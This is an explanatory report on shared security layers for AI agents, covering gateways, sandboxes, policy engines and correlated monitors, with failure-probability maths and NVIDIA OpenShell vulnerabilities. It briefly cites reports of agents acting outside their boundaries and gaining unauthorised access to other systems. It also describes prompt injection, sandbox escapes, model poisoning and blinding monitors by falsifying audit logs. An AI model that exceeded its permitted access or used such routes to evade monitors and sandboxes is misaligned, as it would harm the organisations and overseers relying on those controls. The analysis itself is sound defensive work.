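# Shared security software for AI agents as a single point of failure, and whether open source protects it

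## What a shared agent security layer does

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that its output triggers actions such as running code, reading files or sending requests to other computers. Organisations that run agents usually place security software between the agents and the systems they can reach. This software allows or blocks actions, or limits what they can access. A shared agent security layer is a component of this kind that many organisations use. The main types are guard models, policy engines, gateways and sandboxes.

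If an attacker finds a vulnerability (a flaw they can exploit) in a shared security component, every organisation that runs it is exposed at the same time. Engineers call a component a single point of failure when its failure alone defeats the protection that depends on it. Supporters of open-source software often argue that publishing the code guards against this danger, because anyone can inspect it and report flaws.

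NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Each report describes agents that operated outside their intended boundaries, in some cases gaining unauthorised access to other companies' systems. Those agents ran with reduced safeguards in the model, so containing them depended largely on the software around the model.

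### The path of one agent action

Suppose a company's finance agent routinely processes invoices that suppliers send by email. It reads the amount and due date from each invoice and posts both to an outside accounting service.

The invoice needs checking first, because anyone can send one. The agent's model receives its text alongside the user's instructions and may follow instructions planted in it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. A guard model is a second model that labels an agent's inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. Here it labels only the invoice text, so it needs no credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) for the mailbox or the accounting service. If it labels a planted instruction acceptable, the attacker can influence what the agent proposes next but gains no direct access to anything.

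*NOMOS* (2026), which presents a policy check for tool calls, notes that guard models filter what an agent says and leave what it does to other controls. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* likewise observes that most existing guardrails were not built to protect agents' operations. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's red team reports that checks relying on a model's judgement regularly failed.

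After reading the invoice, the agent's model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case the destination and the data to send. A policy engine checks the call against written rules, such as one that lets the finance agent post only to the accounting service. It then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. A policy engine need not hold credentials either, but an attacker who alters its rules, or gets a forbidden call past them, can act with whatever authority the agent has.

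A policy check is also useless if an agent can bypass it. In 1972 the security consultant James Anderson set three conditions for a mechanism that controls access: every access must pass through it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these conditions to agents. Rules written into the model's prompt fail all three, and only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. Being outside the model does not guarantee either property. For example, the paper describes three command-line agents that checked file paths in one tool but not in another.

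The permitted call goes to a gateway, a service that relays agents' calls to models or tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Alibaba Cloud runs in production. Its agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface dating from late 2024. The gateway identifies the caller and checks which tools the caller may use. It then looks up the credential that the destination service expects and makes the request on the caller's behalf.

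Under this arrangement the finance agent never handles the accounting service's key, so a planted instruction cannot make it reveal the key. NVIDIA's testers recommend keeping secrets out of an agent's reach for this reason. But the gateway can use the keys of every service behind it, so an attacker who takes it over can act as any of its agents on any of those services, and can read or change the traffic between the agents and the services.

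The sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent's program can reach the whole time it runs. If the agent runs a short script to extract the figures from the invoice, that script has to make a system call, a request to the operating system, each time it opens a file, makes a connection or starts another program. *ClawLess* (2026) translates a security policy into rules for system calls, since an agent depends on them however freely it plans. A sandbox can work without any credentials of its own, although some products combine the roles. NVIDIA assigns isolation, identity, policy, credentials and audit records to one "secure runtime", the layer that its OpenShell occupies. When a sandbox fails, the attacker's code reaches the machine underneath, with whatever files, keys and other agents are on it.

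These checkpoints are not interchangeable, because each works with different information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places where software can check an agent's action. Checks close to the resource have more power to enforce their decisions than checks close to the model, but they have less information about the task and may have no record of why the agent is acting. For example, a sandbox can block a destructive command but cannot determine whether the user's task called for sending a particular email.

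*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested the checks operating together. The sandbox blocked all network access, and a separate program outside it delivered requests to an approved service. This let legitimate uploads through again, but it also let through requests to the same service that contained a secret because of a planted instruction. The study was small and used a single model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that approving a destination is different from approving what is sent there, and the finance agent's posting to the accounting service has the same weakness. Whether a layer is a single point of failure therefore depends on whether anything else checks the same property of the same action.

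### Why organisations share these layers, and why attackers want them

Agents share a security layer largely because it reduces the number of connections needed. If 40 agents each need access to 30 services and every pair requires its own login arrangement, someone has to build and maintain 1,200 arrangements. A gateway in the middle reduces this to 70 connections, one for each agent and each service. Li and colleagues cite this and the duplicated login code they found in separate services as reasons to handle credentials centrally. A gateway also reduces compatibility work. MCP went through four versions in 13 months, and a gateway can handle such changes once for everyone.

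Security is often worse without a shared layer. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes large companies in which each team had set up its own MCP servers. Some servers required no login because they were "internal only", while others used one key for every caller. There was no common log, and nobody could withdraw a person's access in one step. Few teams have a specialist who would catch these mistakes. NVIDIA's testers spent six months examining agents on different frameworks and repeatedly found the same four mistakes: weak control over who could use the agent, tools that allowed arbitrary code to run, unrestricted outbound connections, and exposed secrets.

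According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI offers its own sandbox for agents, while Amazon's Bedrock service and several of Anthropic's tools leave customers to supply one. Those customers have good reason to use an existing product, since a sandbox they built themselves would probably contain more mistakes and get less testing.

A shared security layer is useful because it has privileges that no single agent has and every request must pass through it, but this also makes it worth attacking. The Alibaba Cloud gateway, for example, covers roughly ten thousand operations across 315 of the company's products. When other organisations run the same code, an attacker can use one vulnerability against all of them, which justifies more effort to find it. But *GatewayBench* (2026) finds that gateways have had little evaluation, considering how much now depends on them.

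The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agent systems are an attractive target because of the secrets collected in them. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool attached to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's excessive privileges, then modifies contracts and approves payments. The agencies recommend several overlapping controls to avoid single points of failure, but they also recommend centralised policy decisions on each action. An organisation can do both, but only if the central component is not the only control between an agent and the payment system.

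### Three ways a layer can fail

A security layer's own code can contain a vulnerability that its developers introduced by mistake, usually without noticing. The flaw stays there until someone finds it. NVIDIA OpenShell has had such vulnerabilities. To exploit one, an attacker has to find it and then reach a system running the affected version.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier made up of a year and a number. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, what privileges or user action it requires, and how much it harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. CVSS does not measure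 the risk that comes from many organisations sharing a product. The base score leaves out how many organisations run it, so a flaw in a sandbox with ten users can score the same as one in a sandbox with ten thousand.

A poisoned release is a version of a genuine package to which an attacker has added malicious code, as happened with LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for calls to AI models. The attacker can do this without finding a flaw in the layer's code, by taking over a developer's account or part of the system that builds and publishes the package. Victims then install the malicious code themselves, through the channel that normally brings them security fixes, and it runs with all the layer's privileges.

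The remaining danger is a faulty update, which stops the service without any attacker. An update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. The consequences for an agent security layer depend on whether agents can act while it is down. If they cannot, the finance agent stops posting invoices, and every other agent behind the same component stops working too. If the system lets actions through instead, they go unchecked. NVIDIA advises that when a control is missing, the system should move to a safer state approved in advance. For some physical systems, that means continuing to operate under control rather than stopping abruptly.

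### What "open" can mean

Suppliers use the word "open" for several different things, and each allows an outsider to check something different.

Anyone can read published source code, and an open-source licence also lets them change and redistribute it. When a project is developed in public, outsiders can also follow and discuss proposed changes and contribute their own. A project can be open source without being developed in public. The programmer Eric Raymond gives the core of the text editor Emacs as an example. Its source code was freely available, but its developers worked on it between infrequent releases with little outside involvement.

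When a guard model is called "open", this often means that its weights are published. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour. Mozilla.ai's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) argues that open guard models make independent evaluation possible, where outsiders previously could see only a proprietary filter's unexplained refusals. This is useful, but it relies on running the model on test cases. Nobody can find an error by reading billions of weights, as a reviewer can by reading code, and correcting one may require retraining.

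A package is reproducible if anyone can build it from the published source and get a file that is bit-for-bit identical to the one users install. Without this, or some other reliable evidence of how the developers built the package, a person who has read the source has to trust that the download matches it.

Marketing tends to merge these meanings. Obot's *Top 5 Open Source AI Security Tools in 2026*, which includes the company's own tool, tells readers that open tools let them verify what happens to their prompts and data. That is true in principle, but it doesn't mean anyone has done so for a given release.

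### Raymond's claim and the steps it needs

The best-known argument for the safety of open code comes from Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, which he first presented in 1997. It contrasts software that a small group builds in private with the open development of Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds started. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summarises the argument as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His more formal version makes the weaker claim that, with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be characterised quickly and someone will find the fix obvious.

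Raymond reasons that debugging divides well among many people. Each new user stresses the program differently and brings different tools and habits, which raises the chance that a given bug will be easy for someone. Torvalds corrected one part of this, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

The chapter is about debugging and does not discuss attackers, which limits how far its argument applies to security. Users complain about ordinary bugs that disrupt their work, but a vulnerability in a sandbox can exist in code that works perfectly for every legitimate user, and may be found only when someone tries to break it. Having many users therefore does not guarantee that anyone is looking for vulnerabilities. Raymond also assumes public development with active co-developers, so publishing the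 source code is not enough to meet his conditions.

For open source to protect the company with the finance agent from a vulnerability in its gateway or sandbox, all of the following have to happen:

1. Someone with the necessary skill reads the part of the code that contains the vulnerability, which may be in a component borrowed from another project.
2. That person recognises the vulnerability before an attacker can make use of it.
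3. The finder reports it, and a developer writes a fix that works.
4. The package that users download matches the code that reviewers read.
5. The company installs the fixed version before an attacker exploits the old one.

Raymond's claim is about the first three steps. The chain can be weak even if each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time. A poisoned release can break the fourth step no matter how many people have read the source. Faulty updates arrive through the fifth step, and the faster users install new versions, the more users a faulty update reaches before anybody notices.

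## How sharing a component links separate failures

Suppose 1,000 companies run agents, and each company's security layer has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker through. On average, attackers get into 10 companies a year, whether each company runs its own layer or they all run the same product. But sharing a product changes how those failures are spread across the years.

If the 1,000 companies run separate layers that fail independently, attackers break into between 4 and 16 of them in most years, and the chance of 30 or more break-ins in a year is below one in a million. If the companies share a layer that fails for all of them at once, attackers get into all 1,000 in one year out of 100 on average, and into none in the other 99.

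If N deployments each fail with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np whether they fail independently or together. The variance, the average squared distance from that expected number, is Np(1-p) if the deployments fail independently, because the variances of independent events add up. If they fail together, the number of failures is N times a single yes-or-no event, and multiplying by N multiplies the variance by N², to N²p(1-p). For the 1,000 companies, the variances are 9.9 and 9,900, and the standard deviations, which are their square roots, are about 3 and about 99.

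Real deployments fall between these extremes, since some companies run an unaffected version and attackers don't reach everyone. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' failures, the variance is Np(1-p)(1 + (N-1)ρ). With this many deployments, even a weak correlation makes bad years much worse. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 32.

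Sharing also makes the risk harder to measure. With 1,000 independent layers, one year of incident reports gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. A shared layer that fails completely once every 20 years on average has about a 60% chance of no such failure in its first decade, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is safe.

Insurers and financial supervisors care about this because they have to survive the worst years. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a population of agents that each suffer their own random losses plus a loss from a common shock. As the population grows, the random losses average out, leaving the common loss. If the shock has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the average annual loss from it is 1% of the full loss. Averaged over only the worst 5% of years, it is 20%, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that figure.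 Nagaraj and Lee focus mainly on agents built on the same AI model, though they treat a bad update or a poisoned dependency as the same kind of shock. Their parameters are illustrative, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely such a shock is.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments already depend on three model providers, and it advises insurers to exclude losses from a provider's failure for now. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that when critical sectors such as finance and healthcare rely on a few AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many organisations at once. A shared agent security layer adds another common dependency, and its failure can affect companies that use different models.

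### Two layers with a shared cause of failure

A company can put a second layer of security behind the first, such as a sandbox behind a gateway. If each fails with probability q = 0.01, and they fail independently, both fail with probability q², or 0.0001. But one mistake can defeat both if the two products use the same library to read web addresses, or if the same administrator configured them.

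Reliability engineers describe this with the beta-factor model. A fraction β of each layer's failures come from a cause that takes out both layers, and the rest are independent. The shared cause strikes with probability βq. Each layer also fails for its own reasons with probability (1-β)q, so both do so with probability ((1-β)q)². The chance that both layers fail is therefore approximately:

βq + ((1-β)q)²

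With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is 11 times the figure for independent layers.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both layers fail | Multiple of the independent case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 |

At β = 0.1, the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total risk. Adding a third layer exposed to the same cause would lower the total only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Instead, replacing one layer with something that has less in common with the other, so that β falls to 0.01, would cut the risk by about four-fifths.

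*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems deliberately designed to differ. There is little reason to expect values that low for two software products that import the same open-source libraries.

### When a shared layer is still the better choice

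The calculations so far use the same failure rate, p, for shared and separate layers, but a shared layer should fail less often. A thousand companies that pool their money can pay for specialists and testing that none of them could afford alone. When somebody finds a vulnerability in the shared layer, one fix serves every user, whereas 1,000 separate layers need 1,000 separate investigations. The question is how far p has to fall to make up for the linked failures.

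Suppose each home-made layer fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Attackers then get into 50 of the 1,000 companies on average. If the companies instead share one layer that fails with probability p, a failure exposes all 1,000 at once, and the average is 1,000p. If harm grows in proportion to the number of companies hit, the shared layer does less harm on average whenever p is below 0.05, meaning whenever it is less likely to fail than a home-made one.

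Harm may grow faster than that. When one payment processor goes down, its customers can switch to another, and incident-response firms have staff to spare. When all the processors go down together, customers have no alternative and the firms are short of staff. If harm grows with the square of the number hit, the average of that square for the home-made layers is the variance plus the square of the mean, 47.5 + 2,500, or about 2,548. For the shared layer it is 1,000,000p. The break-even point is now about 0.0025, so the shared layer has to be about 20 times as reliable as a home-made one.

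If the shared layer fails with probability 0.01, it is five times as reliable as the home-made layers. It then causes a fifth as much harm as they do if harm is proportional to the number of companies that fail, but about four times as much if harm grows with the square of that number. Whether sharing is wise at that level of reliability depends on how much worse it is for 1,000 companies to fail in one week than over several years. That depends partly on the economy around them, so it can't be determined by inspecting the code.

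The break-even calculation favours home-made layers by assuming that they fail independently. Their failures are partly linked because companies copy the same examples and make the same mistakes, as NVIDIA's testers found. If the correlation between those failures is 0.1, the squared harm from home-made layers increases too, and the break-even rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0073.

Other assumptions favour the shared layer. The calculation treats p as fixed, although a widely used layer attracts more effort from attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the risk of a common shock rises with the number of agents if the attacker's reward does too and the cost of the attack stays the same. The benefit of a single fix also depends on users installing it, and the update channel can itself cause a common failure, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

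The companies could also divide evenly among ten shared layers. If those layers fail independently, the break-even under squared harm is about 0.021, so each layer has to be only a little over twice as reliable as a home-made one. Using ten suppliers preserves most of the benefit of pooling, provided they don't all depend on the same component.

### The monoculture debate

A monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software and so share its vulnerabilities. The term comes from farming, where it means growing a single crop. In *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security specialists applied the idea to Microsoft Windows. They argued that a single flaw could expose most of the world's computers at once because most of them ran Windows, and that governments should encourage a mix of operating systems. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender,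 Breaker* that other researchers have since made the same argument about shared machine-learning models.

Geer and his co-authors were writing at a time of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Diversity is especially effective against worms because their spread depends on the average number of further systems that each infected system infects. Nagaraj and Lee apply the standard result for randomly connected networks to agents. If the average is 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the population. If it is 1 or below, outbreaks reach only a negligible fraction of a large population. Replacing some systems with ones the worm can't infect may bring the average below 1, which also protects the systems that still have the flaw.

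Agent security layers may not get this benefit. An attacker who finds a flaw in a gateway can search for every exposed copy and attack each one directly, and a poisoned release reaches its victims through the package repository. Neither attack has to spread from victim to victim. Diversity still reduces the number of systems with the flaw, but only in proportion to the number of copies replaced with different software.

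The Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider said in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the monoculture argument was an oversimplification because it ignored how attackers respond to each defence. Many attacks exploit how a system is configured, and a monoculture helps against these because experts can work out one safe configuration and copy it everywhere. Attackers would then turn to flaws in the software itself. Birman and Schneider's answer to those was automated diversity, in which a tool varies each copy of the same program. For example, the tool can place code and data at different memory addresses in each copy, so that an attack relying on one copy's addresses fails on the others.

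The first half of their argument fits agent security layers well. The large companies described earlier, where each team ran its own tool servers, suffered from bad configuration, and a standard gateway removes much of it. Automated diversity is less promising here, because moving code around in memory hinders attacks that corrupt memory but doesn't fix mistakes in logic. If a policy engine parses a file path incorrectly and allows a forbidden action, every copy will make the same mistake, wherever its code sits in memory.

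Both sides would accept that variety reduces the damage from a flaw that only some systems have. They disagree about how much security an organisation loses by maintaining that variety. The benefit also depends on whether programs that look different have different flaws, which researchers have tested directly.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on N-version programming, a method in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on each answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked in Pascal from one specification, without communicating with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test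 cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Although the students had shared no code, they had found the same parts of the problem hard and made similar mistakes there.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

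Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Changing the language or the coding tool gave limited protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, in 81 the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs had made the same geometrical mistake. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

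Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They conclude that the method is worth using even though the failures are linked. But much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting one very poor program, which accounts for more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Voting also can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

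The replication used one specification and one attempt per combination, so the exact counts could easily change. Testing on random inputs is a more serious limitation for security, because an attacker who has found a fault that shows up on only 419 inputs in a million will send one of those 419 every time.

These results also weaken the case for home-made layers. If 1,000 companies each ask a coding agent to write a gateway from the same public description of a protocol, many of the programs may have the same flaw, even if they look different.

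The statisticians Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained such coincidences with a model that Ghanem adapts to AI systems that write and check code. In the model, some kinds of input are harder than others. The chance that both systems fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of those rates across inputs, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. For example, suppose two guard models always catch the same 90% of attacks, and each misses the other 10% half the time. Each then misses 5% of attacks overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.25% of attacks, but they actually both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. This happens even if the two models have no component in common.

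### More copies of one monitor

The same problem limits what a company gains by running several AI monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model to AI auditors that share components with the agent they check, such as the underlying model. With probability γ, a fault falls in a blind spot that comes from the shared components, and every auditor misses it. Otherwise each auditor misses it independently with probability q. With k auditors, the chance that the fault escapes is:

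γ + (1-γ)qᵏ

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. If an auditor misses 10% of faults and γ = 0.046, two such auditors together miss about 4.9%, and three or a hundred miss about 4.6%. Two auditors that failed independently would miss 1%, so adding one independent reviewer would reduce missed faults more than adding any number of copies.

Most of this follows from the assumptions. One is that every copy always misses every blind-spot fault. In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same question, so repetition might catch some of those faults. The value of γ is inferred from an earlier measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Those judges were rating generated text, not auditing agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that 0.046 is the largest floor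 consistent with that measurement and the real floor could be close to zero.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a milder conclusion from a different model, in which monitors take repeated noisy readings of an agent's behaviour. If the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, the variance of the average of N monitors' readings is r + (1-r)/N times that of a single monitor. With r = 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and no number of monitors can bring it below 50%. This limits how much information the monitors get from each reading, but they can still detect the attack more slowly by taking more readings. Slow detection may be good enough when someone can reverse the agent's actions, but it's little help once a payment has gone out. Nagaraj and Lee also describe a case where five monitors read the same audit log, so an attacker who falsifies the log blinds all five.

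Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks on agent actions fail together. The checks were four AI judges and a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules, tested on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. In the beta-factor formula, this corresponds to a β of about 0.46. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Using judges from different companies helped little.

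A check's individual score was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered the layer's own miss rate by a fifth. But when the layer was combined with any three of the judges, the combination caught no more cases than it had with the original rules, because the judges already caught the additional cases.

Yang could not determine how much of the link between judges came from their similar construction and how much from some actions being hard to judge. The sample was too small to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, although it showed no sign of a link. An independent check can also be weak. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 actions from areas that the standard rules didn't cover. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows both the rules and the judge will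 look for actions that both miss, and the 1.3% rate doesn't measure how hard those are to find.

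## Vulnerabilities in the layer's own code: NVIDIA OpenShell

NVIDIA OpenShell combines a sandbox, a policy engine and a gateway for AI agents in one open-source product. Other software companies have built it into their own products, so a vulnerability in OpenShell can expose the customers of several suppliers at once. On 25 August 2026, about five months after the first public preview, NVIDIA disclosed six vulnerabilities in OpenShell and twelve in NemoClaw, a companion product that runs on it.

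### How OpenShell works

The central service is the gateway. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the gateway stores policies, settings and credential records, checks who may use the system, and creates sandboxes with existing tools such as Docker and Kubernetes. It can run on one developer's computer or serve many teams from a cluster.

Every sandbox contains a supervisor, a program that starts before the agent. The supervisor connects to the gateway, fetches the policy and launches the agent as a separate process with fewer privileges. The supervisor is outside the agent's process but inside the same sandbox, an arrangement that NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, describes less exactly as enforcement outside the agent's workload.

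The operator writes the policy in a text file. For the finance agent in the earlier example, the file would list the folders the agent may read or change, the address of the accounting service, and the program allowed to connect to it. OpenShell blocks any connection that the policy doesn't list, and a person can then approve it.

When the agent posts an invoice, the request goes through these steps:

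1. The sandbox's network has only one way out, which leads to OpenShell's proxy, a program that relays and inspects traffic.
2. The proxy asks the operating system which program opened the connection, and checks that nobody has replaced that program since its first use.
3. The policy engine compares the program, the destination and the port with the policy.
4. If the policy has rules for individual requests, the proxy decrypts the request and checks what it would do. It can let the agent read records through an interface but stop it from changing them.
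5. The supervisor swaps a placeholder in the request for the real key to the accounting service, and the request leaves the sandbox.

The agent therefore never holds the key. Requests to AI models take a separate route, where OpenShell adds the model provider's key in a similar way.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits on files and processes. One kernel feature, Landlock, denies access to unlisted paths, and another, seccomp, blocks system calls that a program could use to break out of its container or read other programs' memory. These limits also apply to any code that the agent writes and runs. The operator has to recreate the sandbox to change them, but can change network rules while the sandbox is running.

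### What the policy prover checks

A long policy can permit more than its author intended, especially when several rules combine. OpenShell includes a policy prover that looks for such mistakes using formal logic. Let P(a) mean that the policy permits action a, and B(a) that the action is inside the boundary the operator has set. The prover searches for an action that satisfies:

P(a) and not B(a)

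It does this with Z3, a program that tries to find values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or prove that none exist. If Z3 finds such an action, the reviewer gets an example of what the policy wrongly allows. If it proves there are none, the policy stays within the boundary for every action in the model, which testing cases one at a time could not confirm. The version that Watson (2026) submitted to the repository in April checked whether data can leave the sandbox and whether an agent can write to a service that was meant to be read-only under the policy.

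The proof covers the policy but not the code that enforces it. In Watson's version, the search for ways data could leave skips destinations where request inspection is on and working, which is safe only if the inspection code is correct. One of the vulnerabilities disclosed in August, CVE-2026-65092, let requests bypass the rules this inspection is supposed to enforce. A policy could therefore pass the prover while an affected sandbox let through requests the policy prohibited.

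### Which parts the protection depends on

The supervisor sets up the network, file, process and credential protections, so one mistake in it could defeat several of them. In the beta-factor model described earlier, these protections share a cause of failure even though they look like separate layers. The startup code is particularly sensitive because the supervisor needs high privileges to build the sandbox's network and has to give them up before the agent runs. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* sets out seven steps for this and explains why their order matters. For example, the supervisor has to drop its privileges before it applies the file restrictions, because those restrictions limit access to files it needs to drop its privileges.

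The gateway supplies policies and credentials to every sandbox attached to it. An attacker who takes over a gateway on one developer's computer can reach that developer's agents, but on a shared cluster the attacker can reach every team's agents.

OpenShell also depends on code that NVIDIA doesn't control, including the kernel and the software that runs the containers. On Kubernetes, an optional setting limits the damage from flaws in that code by giving an attacker who escapes from a container only an unprivileged user's access to the host. As of June 2026, this setting was off by default, and NVIDIA had not verified that it worked with the company's GPU plugin.

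Other defaults in the June guide leave gaps. If an operator adds rules for individual requests, OpenShell logs violations but lets the requests through until the operator switches to blocking. NVIDIA recommends starting this way because untested rules may stop the agent from working. OpenShell applies Landlock on a "best effort" basis, so if the kernel doesn't support it, the sandbox runs without Landlock's file restrictions and records a high-severity warning. An operator can also let people use a Kubernetes gateway without logging in, although NVIDIA advises this only for trusted local development or behind a fully trusted proxy.

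These choices are convenient for a developer trying out the software. But a company that copies the default settings to every team also copies the gaps, and it can easily forget to switch from logging to blocking because the agents work normally without blocking.

### From the March preview to the August bulletin

NemoClaw entered early preview on 16 March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. It installs OpenClaw, software for always-on AI assistants, inside OpenShell sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* says NemoClaw adds a program on the host computer, an integration layer inside the sandbox, and a "blueprint" file that defines the sandbox's contents, policies and model settings.

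MITRE's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) records a vulnerability in NemoClaw that NVIDIA published on 28 April. When NemoClaw created a sandbox, it failed to properly restrict the host's environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to programs and that often contain passwords or keys. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent send those variables out. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives a CVSS score of 8.6, and RedGem's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) lists all versions before 0.0.18 as affected. OpenShell is designed to keep credentials away from the agent, but NemoClaw, its companion product, could bring them into the sandbox through the environment variables.

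The August bulletin was much larger, with 18 CVEs according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. NVIDIA rated two of the six OpenShell vulnerabilities critical, two high and two medium. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), urging users and administrators to apply any necessary updates.

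Both critical vulnerabilities scored 9.9. One of them, CVE-2026-65093, lets an attacker escape from the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) classifies it as an uncontrolled search path, meaning that a program looks for something it needs in a place an attacker may control. The attack is easy, works over a network, requires no action by a user and causes harm beyond the vulnerable component. It requires low privileges, and the score would be 10 if it required none. This requirement may offer little protection, since an agent that runs code in a sandbox already has some privileges there.

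In the other critical vulnerability, CVE-2026-65083, the interface that creates sandboxes accepts inputs it should forbid. An attacker who can exploit it may not need to break out of a correctly built sandbox.

OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes a flaw that lets a malicious gateway run operating-system commands. The gateway is supposed to decide what agents may do, and other parts of OpenShell rely on it for instructions, but software connected to it shouldn't run whatever commands a message contains.

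Several of the NemoClaw vulnerabilities are in supporting features. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw InstaExec* (2026) describes one that could allow untrusted code to run during installation. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65082* (2026) describes another in a migration command, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Linux Remote-Access Helper Weak Auth Vulnerability* (2026) describes weak authentication in a remote-access tool. Anderson's third condition was that a security mechanism should be small enough to analyse completely. Each convenience feature that handles credentials or runs with high privileges makes complete analysis harder, even if the core sandbox code doesn't change.

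Outside researchers demonstrated an attack using CVE-2026-65105, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*. NemoClaw can use Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the user's own computer. A malicious web page could reach Ollama and alter the model the agent used. The sandbox's controls didn't prevent this because it happened in the layer that supplies the model.

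| CVE | Component | Type | CVSS score | Affected versions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65093 | OpenShell for Linux | Sandbox escape | 9.9 | 0 to 0.0.33 | Lutra Security |
| CVE-2026-65083 | OpenShell interface for creating sandboxes | Forbidden input accepted | 9.9 | – | Security NEXT |
| CVE-2026-65091 | OpenShell, all platforms | Command injection by a malicious gateway | 8.8 | 0 to 0.0.33 | OSV, CERT.hr |
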